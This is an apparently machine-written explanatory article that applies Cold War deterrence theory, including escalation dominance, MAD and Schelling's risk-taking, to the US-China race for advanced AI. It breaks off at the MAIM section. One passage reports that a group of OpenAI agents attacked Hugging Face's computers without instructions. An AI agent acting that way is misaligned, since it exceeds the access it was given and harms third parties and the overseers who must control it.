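# Escalation dominance and mutually assured destruction as stability concepts for AI arms races

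## Escalation dominance and mutually assured destruction in the Cold War

Escalation dominance and mutually assured destruction (MAD) are two ideas from Cold War nuclear strategy about what keeps armed rivals from fighting. Escalation dominance is an advantage at the present level of conflict and at every higher one, so that the rival gains nothing by intensifying the conflict. MAD is the condition in which each side can still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack, so that whichever side starts a nuclear war is destroyed too. Both ideas now appear in debates about artificial intelligence because some strategists think the most advanced AI could change the balance of power between the United States and China as abruptly as the atomic bomb changed world politics after 1945. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, argues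 for borrowing from nuclear deterrence theory because strategic studies has no other body of thought as rich on mutual vulnerability and the management of escalation. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Gavin (2026) also looks to the American experience with nuclear weapons for guidance on new technologies. One proposal for AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), takes its name from MAD.

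Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Automated AI research means AI systems designing their successors with little or no human work. If each generation speeds up the next, the first state to automate AI research might quickly pull ahead of its rivals. This possibility is a large part of why people describe AI competition as an arms race.

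### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect harm or failure. At the end of the 1950s, the political scientist Glenn Snyder gave names to two ways of doing this. In deterrence by punishment, a state that fears invasion threatens to bomb the invader's cities afterwards. In deterrence by denial, it stations enough troops on the border that the invasion would probably fail. Denial is usually easier to believe, since a state under attack wants to defend itself anyway. A rival may doubt a threat of punishment because, once the attack has happened, carrying out the threat may only bring the victim more harm.

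Nuclear weapons made denial very hard, because a defence that stops nine out of ten warheads still lets one destroy a city. Bernard Brodie, one of the first civilian nuclear strategists, concluded in 1946 that the main job of armed forces had changed from winning wars to averting them. With denial so hard, averting war depended on the threat of punishment, which in turn depended on which weapons would survive an attack.

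A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can fire. A second strike is the attacked state's retaliation. Suppose a state has 100 missiles and a surprise attack destroys 90 of them. If each of the ten remaining missiles can destroy a city, the attacker loses ten cities, and few political aims are worth that. But if the attack destroys all 100, the attacker escapes unharmed, and each side has reason to strike before the other does. So the size of an arsenal matters less than whether enough of it will survive. The superpowers therefore put missiles in submarines and hardened silos and kept bombers on alert. Once both had a secure second strike, neither could prevent retaliation by attacking first.

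### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist who helped found the Hudson Institute, thought this reasoning was incomplete. A state safe from all-out attack might still have to decide how to respond to a blockade, a border war or a single nuclear explosion. In *On Escalation* (1965) he arranged such possibilities on an escalation ladder, ordered from minor pressure to all-out war. The ladder has forty-four rungs and six thresholds (Harvard Crimson, 1965), which divide the rungs into seven groups. The bottom rung is an "ostensible crisis", which neither side takes seriously, and the top rung is a "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. The examples below come from Kahn's descriptions of the rungs, as reproduced in the Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*.

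| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis maneuvering | A solemn declaration of resolve |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | A show of force |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | A large conventional war, or a nuclear ultimatum |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | A local nuclear strike meant as a warning |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | A nuclear explosion over an empty desert in the enemy's homeland |
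| 32–38 | Military central wars | An attack on the enemy's missiles that avoids cities |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | The exchange of city for city, and finally spasm war |

In passages that the Hudson Institute has collected, Kahn called the ladder a convenient list of options and stressed that no path up it was inevitable. He was arguing against the belief that any nuclear war must immediately become total. It shocked him that both militarists and pacifists saw humanitarian merit in that belief because they thought it made war unthinkable. He argued that leaders who knew of the intermediate steps could stop on one of them. He also thought some thresholds were much firmer than others. He considered the line between using and not using nuclear weapons the clearest available once a war had begun, but he expected two or three uses to weaken it badly.

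Kahn's original definition of escalation dominance, quoted in a War on the Rocks article, says that the side that has it enjoys "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder". This is a fairly modest condition, since the region may be small. Kahn added that escalation dominance depends on what each side can do on the present rung, what each expects to happen on the other rungs, and what means each has of moving the conflict there. In a book published in 1984, after his death, he set a stronger condition, that Soviet leaders should always prefer conciliation to further escalation. Later writers mostly mean this stronger condition, which in Snyder's terms is deterrence by denial on every rung. Fitzsimmons (2017), in *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*, describes it as superiority across so many rungs that the rival always sees further escalation as a losing bet. He quotes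 Colin Gray and Keith Payne, who wrote in 1980 that American forces should deny the Soviet Union any plausible hope of success at any level of strategic conflict.

Kahn knew that he was asking for far larger forces than a second strike required. He justified them by the American promise to defend Western Europe, an example of extended deterrence. NATO expected to lose a conventional war against the Warsaw Pact, so the United States would have had to use nuclear weapons first. A threat to start a war that would destroy American cities was hard to believe, but it was easier to believe a threat to move up one rung of the escalation ladder, to a level where the United States held the advantage and the Soviet Union had no better rung to move to. Kahn also wanted some ability to limit the damage to the United States if deterrence failed, which a purely retaliatory force would not provide.

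A hypothetical case shows what escalation dominance requires. State A wants a territory that state B holds. The escalation ladder has four rungs: harassment at sea, border fighting, full conventional war, and nuclear strikes on armies in the field. A would win on rungs 1 to 3, and B would win on rung 4. The payoff numbers represent how much each side values each outcome.

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
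| A leaves the territory alone | 0 | 0 |
| A wins on rungs 1 to 3 and B gives in | +5 | −8 |
| B climbs to rung 4 and A cannot answer | −20 | −3 |
| Both have a secure second strike and rung 4 leads to total war | −100 | −100 |

When A has no nuclear answer, B climbs after losing on rung 3, because it loses only 3 by climbing and 8 by accepting defeat. A can foresee this and leaves the territory alone, since it would get −20 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. A's marked advantages over most of the ladder might satisfy Kahn's first definition, but they are useless because B can move the conflict to the one rung where B wins. To change this, A must become stronger on rung 4 and then on whatever rung lies above it, so a policy of escalation dominance has no obvious stopping point short of the top.

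The calculation changes again in the last row of the table, where both sides have a secure second strike and escalating leads to total war. B must choose between losing 8 by giving in and losing 100 by escalating. It will give in, and because A expects this, A can take the territory. The loss of 100 is a mutual destruction penalty, a loss that a move inflicts on both the mover and its rival, and here it makes B's threat to escalate not credible. On this reasoning, NATO's nuclear guarantee was worth little once the Soviet Union could retaliate.

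### Schelling's competition in risk-taking

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, found a solution to this difficulty that did not require B to win on any rung. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) granted that nobody will believe a threat to commit suicide. But a state can credibly take a step that might lead to ruin through events it does not fully control. He called this the threat that leaves something to chance. In his example, if one passenger in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over and drown both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the danger is real whatever he intends.

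Suppose B now takes a step, such as sending an armed convoy through A's lines, that carries a probability p of total war if both sides stand their ground. If A stands firm, it gains 5 if war does not come and loses 100 if it does. On average A gets 5(1 − p) − 100p, which is better than withdrawing only while p is below about 4.8 per cent. B is certain to lose 8 if it gives in, so it would rather accept any risk up to 8 per cent, provided that A then withdraws. At a risk of 6 per cent, B is willing to stay and A is not. B prevails because it cares more about the outcome, although it is weaker on three rungs and has no advantage on the fourth. But neither side knows the other's limit, and a wrong guess leaves both running a risk that neither wanted.

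Western troops in Europe were often compared to a trip wire that would set off general war if the Soviets touched it. Schelling preferred the image of a series of wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of an explosion rising as the attacker moves from one wire to the next. He likewise described the brink of war as a curved slope that grows steeper and more slippery, where nobody can tell exactly how great the danger is. The threat of a limited war could therefore deter even if the side making it expected to lose, because any limited war carried a small chance of becoming an enormous one.

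This form of pressure also endangers the state that uses it. Schelling compared subjecting an enemy and oneself to a 1 per cent risk of disaster each week to subjecting both to roughly 1 per cent of the damage each week. Over a year, that risk adds up to about 41 per cent, so he wanted the demand to be one the other side could meet quickly. He also distinguished deterring from compelling. A state can deter by putting its car in the road and leaving the other driver to decide whether to collide, but to compel a driver who is already in the road to move, it has to start the collision itself.

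Gavin, in *Book Review Roundtable*, recounts that President Kennedy read a memorandum by Schelling in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Schelling advised that if nuclear weapons were ever used in a conflict over Berlin, the purpose should be to raise the risk for the Soviet leaders, with the destruction of the target "incidental to the message". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, noted that the paper had made a deep impression on the president. Gavin objects that a government attacked with a nuclear weapon might well misread the message and fire everything it had.

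Kahn and Schelling were closer than they are usually portrayed. In *The Concept of Escalation*, Kahn (1970) wrote of a "competition in risk-taking" and held that fear of the other side's overreaction restrains a state more than the losses from the escalation itself. They disagreed about how much control leaders have over escalation. Escalation dominance assumes that leaders can choose a rung on the escalation ladder and stay on it well enough for an advantage there to matter. Schelling's threat works only because leaders cannot be sure of doing so. He thought this uncertainty was normal for governments, whose decisions in a crisis can depend on false alarms and on who happens to be in the room.

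### Jervis on superiority

In *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979), the political scientist Robert Jervis used Schelling's argument to attack the pursuit of superiority altogether. He described two camps. One favored assured destruction, reasoning that any nuclear war would become total, so the United States needed only to be certain it could destroy Soviet cities after absorbing a first strike. The other favored flexible response, with nuclear options suited to many lesser contingencies. Critics of assured destruction said it was not credible and would be catastrophic if it failed, while critics of flexible response called it costly, ineffective and dangerous. Jervis sided broadly with assured destruction, arguing that military superiority had once guaranteed victory but no longer did.

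Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), set out two tests for winning a war. A state passes the first if it comes out of the war better off than it went in. It passes the second, weaker test if fighting left it better off than making the concessions that would have avoided the war. Britain and France failed the first test in the Second World War but passed the second, since submission to the Nazis would have been worse. Every participant in an all-out nuclear war would fail both. Borrowing a phrase, Jervis wrote that what matters about nuclear weapons is "mutual kill" rather than overkill. He therefore thought the useful question was whether the "winner" would regret having fought, and that it was a mistake to ask, as some American officials had, whether the United States would emerge from a nuclear war in better shape than the Soviet Union.

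The speed of nuclear war adds to the effect. A conventional war takes years to do comparable damage, and either side can open negotiations when losses become too great. Nuclear destruction could be complete in days or hours, so no leader can count on having time to bargain.

Jervis concluded from this that escalation dominance was both unnecessary and dangerous. In his reply to the roundtable that Gavin introduced, he argued that any fighting in Europe would have carried an unpredictable risk of uncontrolled escalation, whichever side was stronger at a given level of conflict, and that this risk was enough to deter. Seeking dominance, however, could feed an arms race and persuade leaders that they could control a nuclear war. He described MAD as a fact and not a policy, meaning that a government may dislike mutual vulnerability but cannot end it by changing its doctrine.

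James Schlesinger, the US defence secretary in the mid-1970s, asked this school why a few limited nuclear options should be dangerous, rather than merely wasteful, if MAD made the world so stable. Jervis admitted that he had not given the problem his full attention. He also accepted that deterrence depends on what the adversary believes. If American limited options impressed Soviet leaders, those options had some political use, even if firing the weapons would have led to disaster. This seems to concede that superiority can matter if enough people think it does, which makes the argument about capabilities partly one about beliefs. Fitzsimmons uses the same point against advocates of superiority. Superiority deters nobody who fails to recognise it, and a rival that has already gambled a great deal may not be looking for reasons to back down.

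The dispute over how much nuclear capability is enough continues. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) restates Jervis's case in terms of sufficiency. It argues that a state needs a force that can survive any attack and inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation, and that capability beyond that signals offensive intent and invites countermeasures.

### From assured destruction to the ABM Treaty

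The policy later called MAD began as a way to limit military spending. Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, at first favoured aiming at Soviet forces and sparing cities. The armed services could use that doctrine to keep justifying new weapons, since every additional Soviet missile was an additional target. McNamara turned instead to "assured destruction", the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after a surprise first strike. By the late 1960s he put the required damage at a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He argued that more warheads would add little beyond that level, because the important targets had run out. These figures were a guide to how many weapons to buy, and American war plans continued to include military targets.

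*Weakening the Belief in General War* (1967), a review of Schelling's next book, quotes McNamara as judging forces adequate if they convinced others that starting a general nuclear war would inevitably ruin them. The reviewer contrasts this with Schelling's interest in leaving an enemy a choice between capitulation and devastation. The difference matters because an enemy certain of ruin has a strong reason not to start a war but little reason to stop fighting once it has begun.

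By McNamara's reasoning, missile defences that look harmless in peacetime can make a first strike attractive. In the earlier example, a defence that could never have stopped all 100 of a state's missiles might stop the ten left after a surprise attack. A state facing such defences can be expected to build more missiles in reply. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, objected in 1967 that a system built to save lives could hardly be a cause of the arms race, but within a few years his government had accepted limits on such systems.

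Donald Brennan, a colleague of Kahn's at the Hudson Institute, objected on similar grounds and did not change his mind. In 1971 he added "mutual" to McNamara's phrase "assured destruction" and pointed out that the initials spelled MAD, which he meant as an insult. Brennan favoured missile defence and thought it perverse for a government to aim to leave its own citizens exposed when it could spend the money on protecting them. The name stuck, and supporters of the idea came to use it too.

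In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Each side gave up the right to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles and could have only two local defence sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. In the roundtable on Jervis, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald writes that the treaty codified mutual vulnerability. The treaty is the clearest case of two rivals agreeing to remain vulnerable to each other's retaliation. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences.

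### Two kinds of stability

Strategists on all sides of these arguments said they wanted stability, but the word can mean either that neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or that neither has an incentive to engage in a nuclear arms race. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, uses a common definition of strategic stability that requires both.

Crisis stability is the absence of a reason to strike first in a crisis. Suppose a state would lose 100 if the enemy struck first, but only 20 if it struck first itself, because its attack would disarm most of the enemy. If q is the probability that the enemy is about to attack, the expected loss from waiting is 100q, so striking first looks better once q exceeds 20 per cent. If the enemy has a secure second strike, so that striking first means losing 95, q must exceed 95 per cent. In the first case, fear can also raise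 q, because each side's fear of attack gives the other more reason to expect one. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this process could lead two rational players, each aware of the other's fear, into war. Neither would need to want anything the other has. An attack made because the enemy's own attack seems imminent is called pre-emptive.

Arms races are stable when states have no reason to build up quickly for fear of falling behind. This kind of stability concerns a period of years rather than the hours that matter for crisis stability. When it is lacking, a state may be tempted to launch a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

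Arms race stability and crisis stability do not always move together. Buying more missile submarines may continue an arms race while reducing the pressure to strike first in a crisis, since submarines are hard to destroy in a first strike. Putting several warheads on each missile increased that pressure. If each side has 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads, an attacker would need 200 missiles to destroy every silo. With three warheads per missile, the attacker needs only 67 and keeps 33 in reserve. Whoever fires first then has a large advantage, even though neither side has added missiles.

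The security dilemma underlies arms racing. As Jervis put it in his 1988 article, a state may be able to make itself safer only by making others less safe. For example, a submarine fleet built to protect one country's coast can threaten another's. Wars have therefore broken out between states that mainly wanted to keep what they had. Jervis thought that nuclear weapons eased the dilemma. A state with a secure second strike does not need to match its rival's arsenal, and states cannot expect an all-out war to make them safer when it would devastate everyone.

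In 1965 Snyder described a drawback of nuclear stability, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox. If each side is sure that the other will not start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight a smaller one, because it is less likely to escalate. This was an urgent problem for the United States, which relied on the fear of nuclear war to protect its allies from conventional attack. In his reply to the roundtable, Jervis wrote that too little stability could produce an inadvertent war, while too much could undercut the guarantee to Europe. Protecting Europe therefore required some risk that a conflict would get out of control.

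Escalation dominance and Schelling's competition in risk-taking are rival answers to this paradox. Kahn would have restored deterrence at lower levels of conflict by being able to win there, whereas Schelling would have relied on the risk that any conflict could escalate to all-out nuclear war. Jervis followed Schelling and added that the defender of the status quo usually has the advantage in these contests, because it tends to care more about the outcome and its rival has to make the first move.

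### The conditions that MAD needed

MAD depends on retaliatory forces that can survive a first strike, not just on destructive weapons, and keeping those forces safe takes constant work. Hanska (2020), in *Theories of nuclear deterrence and escalation*, quotes a 1958 warning by Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND strategist, that the balance "is not automatic", because thermonuclear weapons favour the aggressor and the technology keeps changing. Jervis later admitted that he had taken this condition too lightly by assuming that submarines, bombers and missiles easily gave both superpowers a secure second strike. Declassified evidence showed that American advances in anti-submarine warfare had put Soviet submarines at risk, and that the Soviet warning system was weaker than he had thought.

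A force can't deter an adversary who doesn't know it exists, so each side also had to be able to see roughly what the other had. Nuclear weapons made this easier. According to the Modern War Institute essay, when the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb in 1949, aircraft fitted with paper filters collected the radioactive debris. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw further intelligence. Later, satellites could photograph silos and shipyards, and the ABM Treaty forbade either side to interfere with the satellites.

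Deterrence by retaliation also depends on knowing who attacked. A missile launched from the Soviet Union left little doubt about who had sent it, and Soviet planners knew that. If an attacker could hope to remain unknown or have someone else blamed, the threat of punishment would lose most of its deterrent effect. Misattribution would be worse still, because it would lead to retaliation against a state that had done nothing.

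Attribution was simple partly because there were only two superpowers. Each could size its forces against one opponent and study that opponent for decades. With three rivals of similar strength, a force large enough to retaliate against two of them at once may look to either one like a force built for a first strike. A state weakened by fighting one rival must also worry about what the other will do.

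The last condition is that the penalty must depend on what the rival does, because a danger that is the same however the rival behaves gives it no reason to be cautious. This condition is easy to overlook because nuclear weapons met it so naturally. Schelling observed that in ordinary deterrence, nothing happens unless the enemy acts against the demand. A Soviet government that did not attack could expect not to suffer retaliation, so it had a reason to hold back. He contrasted this with an imaginary box that spins a roulette wheel every day, and could start a world war on any spin, until the enemy complies. A box that was too likely to go off would defeat its own purpose, because the war might start before the enemy had time to give way.

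## The view that the leader in AI will be safest

A state can achieve superiority without its rival's help, whereas mutually assured destruction requires both to have secure arsenals. That is much of superiority's appeal to people who expect little from negotiations with Beijing. They argue that if the United States gets far enough ahead in AI, China would lose any conflict it started and lose more by escalating, so it would have no reason to start one. This is escalation dominance in Kahn's stronger sense, in which the weaker side always prefers conciliation, but here it would rest largely on AI models and computer chips.

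AI might also make dominance easier to achieve than it was in the Cold War. Kahn's policy required separate forces for different rungs of the escalation ladder, because an advantage in tanks was no help in a missile exchange. But a single AI model could find flaws in an enemy's software, sort intercepted messages and help engineers design a drone, so one lead might produce an advantage on many rungs at once. The lead might also grow. *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is the fullest recent statement of this case. It argues that more chips let researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms, and that the advantage will compound as AI systems do more of the research.

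### What dominance would require at each level

A rival that is losing at one level of conflict can move to another, so an advantage in AI has to hold at every level the rival might choose.

| Level of conflict | What the leader would have to do | What could spoil the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Learn the rival's plans and capabilities while hiding its own | A spy, or the theft of its best model |
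| Cyber conflict | Break into the rival's networks and keep the rival out of its own | One neglected route into the power grid |
| Conventional war | Win a regional war, for instance over Taiwan, at an acceptable cost | A rival that puts slightly worse AI into service sooner |
| Production | Replace losses and introduce new weapons faster in a long war | The rival's factories, energy and minerals |
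| Nuclear war | Destroy or intercept nearly all of the rival's nuclear forces | A few surviving submarines or mobile launchers |

The best evidence so far concerns cyber conflict. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Using it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

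But dominance in cyber conflict requires defence as well as attack. If a state can black out its rival's cities but cannot protect its own, the two are mutually vulnerable, however good its hackers are. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay arguing for cooperation, cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years when investigators discovered it in 2023. American companies had the better AI models during that time, but this did not keep the intruders out.

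In conventional war, much depends on how fast armed forces can put a new AI model to use. Anthropic expects advances in targeting or drone coordination to reach the field within weeks. But Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, thinks that once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. In his view, a three-month lead in the models themselves can then quickly disappear.

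The argument about production, made by the advisory firm American Global Strategies (2026), is that AI will become part of the industrial base on which economic and military power rest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, expect AI agents to turn capital into labour, so that a country with more AI chips would in effect have more skilled workers. The United States has a large advantage in chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese producer, will make only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. But a long war requires more than chips. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that arguments for an AI lead treat models as decisive and neglect manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics. Anthropic itself counts abundant, cheap energy among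 China's strengths.

### Dominance below the nuclear level and strategic monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Their examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, letting the leader impose its will on all rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. Other writers call this a decisive advantage. A state might gain it by detecting every submarine in a "transparent ocean", locating all mobile missile launchers, or building a missile defence that could stop retaliation.

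In the earlier example, when states A and B both had a secure second strike, B could prevail in a crisis despite A's subnuclear dominance. It could do so by raising the risk of total war, because B would accept a risk of up to 8 per cent and A only about 4.8 per cent.

Now suppose that AI lets A track most of B's submarines and intercept most of the missiles that survive a first strike, so that A's expected loss from total war falls from 100 to 20. A will then stand firm at any risk below 20 per cent, and B will give way first. With these payoffs, the balance of resolve favours A once that loss falls below about 58. A would therefore gain much of the bargaining power of a strategic monopoly well before it had a perfect defence, and B has reason to worry about partial improvements.

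Jervis's objection to superiority applies to this example. If ten warheads still got through and destroyed ten cities, few governments would regard the loss as only a fifth as bad as total destruction. A also could not test its whole system under realistic conditions before relying on it to protect its cities. These are strong reasons to doubt that a leader would feel safe enough to exploit a near-monopoly, but they may not reassure B, which has to guess how much A's leaders trust their technology.

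A rival might accept subnuclear dominance, since it would lose many disputes but its nuclear weapons would still protect it from conquest. But the leader would find it hard to make a credible promise to stop there. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, so the research that produces better drones could also produce better ways of finding nuclear-armed submarines.

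### Who wants a lead, and how large a lead

The American government wants to win the AI race, but its public statements seldom define winning. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, lists more than 90 measures. In *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House said the plan would bring "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance". David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, argued that the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power. In recordings played on the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the United States wants to keep its lead over China, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says it cannot lose the "AI arms race".

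When a reporter asked President Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". In these comments, neither he nor the cabinet members explained how large a lead would deter China, or why China would tolerate it. Anthropic, which shares the aim of staying ahead, objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Without a finish line, the leader has to renew its advantage indefinitely, just as Kahn's policy had no obvious stopping point.

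In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The physicist Max Tegmark responded that "an AGI race is a suicide race". A year after the recommendation, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams, the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission through Executive Order 14363, which compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission's aim, applying AI to scientific research, is narrower than the commission's.

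*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, December 2024) urged the United States to work with allies to "secure democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was a co-author. Three months later he also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that a bid for strategic monopoly would provoke sabotage. The two positions are compatible if the advantage stops short of a monopoly, so the size of the lead is very important.

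Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coalition of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, deny them to its adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries preferred accepting this bargain to competing. The proposal is close to Kahn's definition of escalation dominance, but adds a reward for conceding. Tegmark notes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei and the RAND Corporation call the strategy an "entente", while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". He considers it contrary to American security interests.

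Amodei has changed his mind about speed but still favours a lead. In January 2026, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), he thought slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he was calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to accelerate AI research and that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without instructions to do so. He now wants outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. But he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian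 Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he still supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

Bill Drexel, a researcher on US-China competition now at the Hudson Institute, argues that near-equality is itself dangerous because two evenly matched powers would abandon restraints to get ahead. He made this case in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He worries less about war than about standards for autonomous weapons, state surveillance, human genetic engineering and the prevention of AI disasters. Because he expects little cooperation from China on any of these, he calls for "decisive technical superiority". He thinks that outcompeting China in spreading AI around the world might do more for safety than limited agreements. Drexel admits that America's decisive nuclear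 advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived and gave way to a long stalemate, which is an awkward precedent for his recommendation.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about safety in a 2026 paper. It argues that if Chinese and American companies are level, each will feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It therefore calls for an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic expects that China would then have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American companies had already released, and that the "overwhelming AI advantage" of the United States would deter aggression. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and could profit from the restrictions it recommends. That does not refute its reasoning, but it is a reason to examine closely the claims it makes with little supporting argument, including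 the one about deterrence.

### Chinese aims

China also aims to be the global leader in AI by 2030, according to *Understanding the AI Competition with China* by BENS, an association of American business executives concerned with national security. Anthropic says that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the American armed forces and eventually surpass them.

But leadership may mean something different in Beijing. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes a Chinese policy that aims to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and AGI is not among its goals. Both the 2017 national AI plan and the later "AI Plus" initiative have this purpose. Chinese state media also describe the American lead as a threat. The *Global Times* newspaper, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the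 Hardest Test*, responded to Amodei's September essay by accusing him of trying to hold back China's development and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

If Chinese leaders do not believe that the side with the most capable model will win a conflict, an American lead in models will do less to deter them, but they will also feel less pressure to stop the United States from reaching AGI first. An American lead will alarm them more if they come to share Washington's view of the stakes.

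### A rival that expects to lose

Escalation dominance can deter a rival that accepts being behind, but a rival that expects to be much weaker in two years may prefer to act while it still can. Suppose B thinks it would lose 60 if A gained a strategic monopoly, and that it could prevent this now at a loss of 20. B would then prefer to act now if it thought A had more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding. Evidence of A's progress raises B's estimate of that chance, so news that reassures A's government can alarm B's. A could promise not to abuse its power, but nothing would force A to keep that promise once it had the monopoly.

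Fear of a rising rival has led to proposals for preventive attack before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, so such fear does not automatically lead to war. In both cases, the proposed attacker was the stronger side. China would be the weaker side if it attacked the United States to halt American AI, which gives Beijing good reason to hesitate.

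But the weaker side could escalate the conflict to a level where the leader had no clear advantage. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a state which believes it is losing, rightly or wrongly, could see defeat as a threat to its existence and consider nuclear options. One would be to explode a nuclear weapon high above the sea off the rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone, and the attacker might gamble that the rival would respond only in kind. Sabotage would be a less drastic way to stop the leader.

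Advocates of superiority reply that China will race whatever the United States does, so restraint would only give China the lead. Leavy (2026) makes this complaint about Amodei's proposal in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Drexel likewise tells critics who fear the race that it is unavoidably under way and that no better alternative is feasible. This reasoning has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would do better by cooperating but each has reason to defect whatever the other does. According to Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Washington thinks it is ahead and sees no reason to slow down, while Beijing thinks it is slightly behind and believes that easing off would mean losing.

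This argument is a good reply to proposals that the United States stop on its own. Bauschard, though otherwise critical of Amodei, agrees that it cannot simply stop while China continues. But the argument does not show that an overwhelming lead is safer than a modest one, and a state can keep up with its rival to avoid being dominated without trying to dominate. Beijing may find the two policies hard to tell apart, because larger data centres, greater secrecy and tighter chip controls serve both. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 describes the leverage the United States would then have over Beijing, but not what China might do while the gap was opening.

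A milder version of the view is that a lead gives the leader time. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) proposes extending the American lead to manage the risks of automated AI research and gain leverage over China, while developing ways for mistrustful states to verify agreements. Amodei now holds a similar view. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he accepts that the size of the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. On this version, a large lead is useful because the leader can give up some of it and still be ahead. But a government that uses a year of its lead for safety loses that year as a military advantage, so it has to choose between the two.

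## The view that rivals should stay able to disable each other's AI projects

A state that expects to lose an AI race can try to stop the leader's project before it succeeds, and a leader that expects this may decide that a bid for dominance is not worth making. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a policy based on this reasoning, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want the United States and China each to stay able to disable the other's most dangerous AI projects, much as each Cold War superpower stayed able to destroy the other's cities.

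### From a bid for dominance to a standoff

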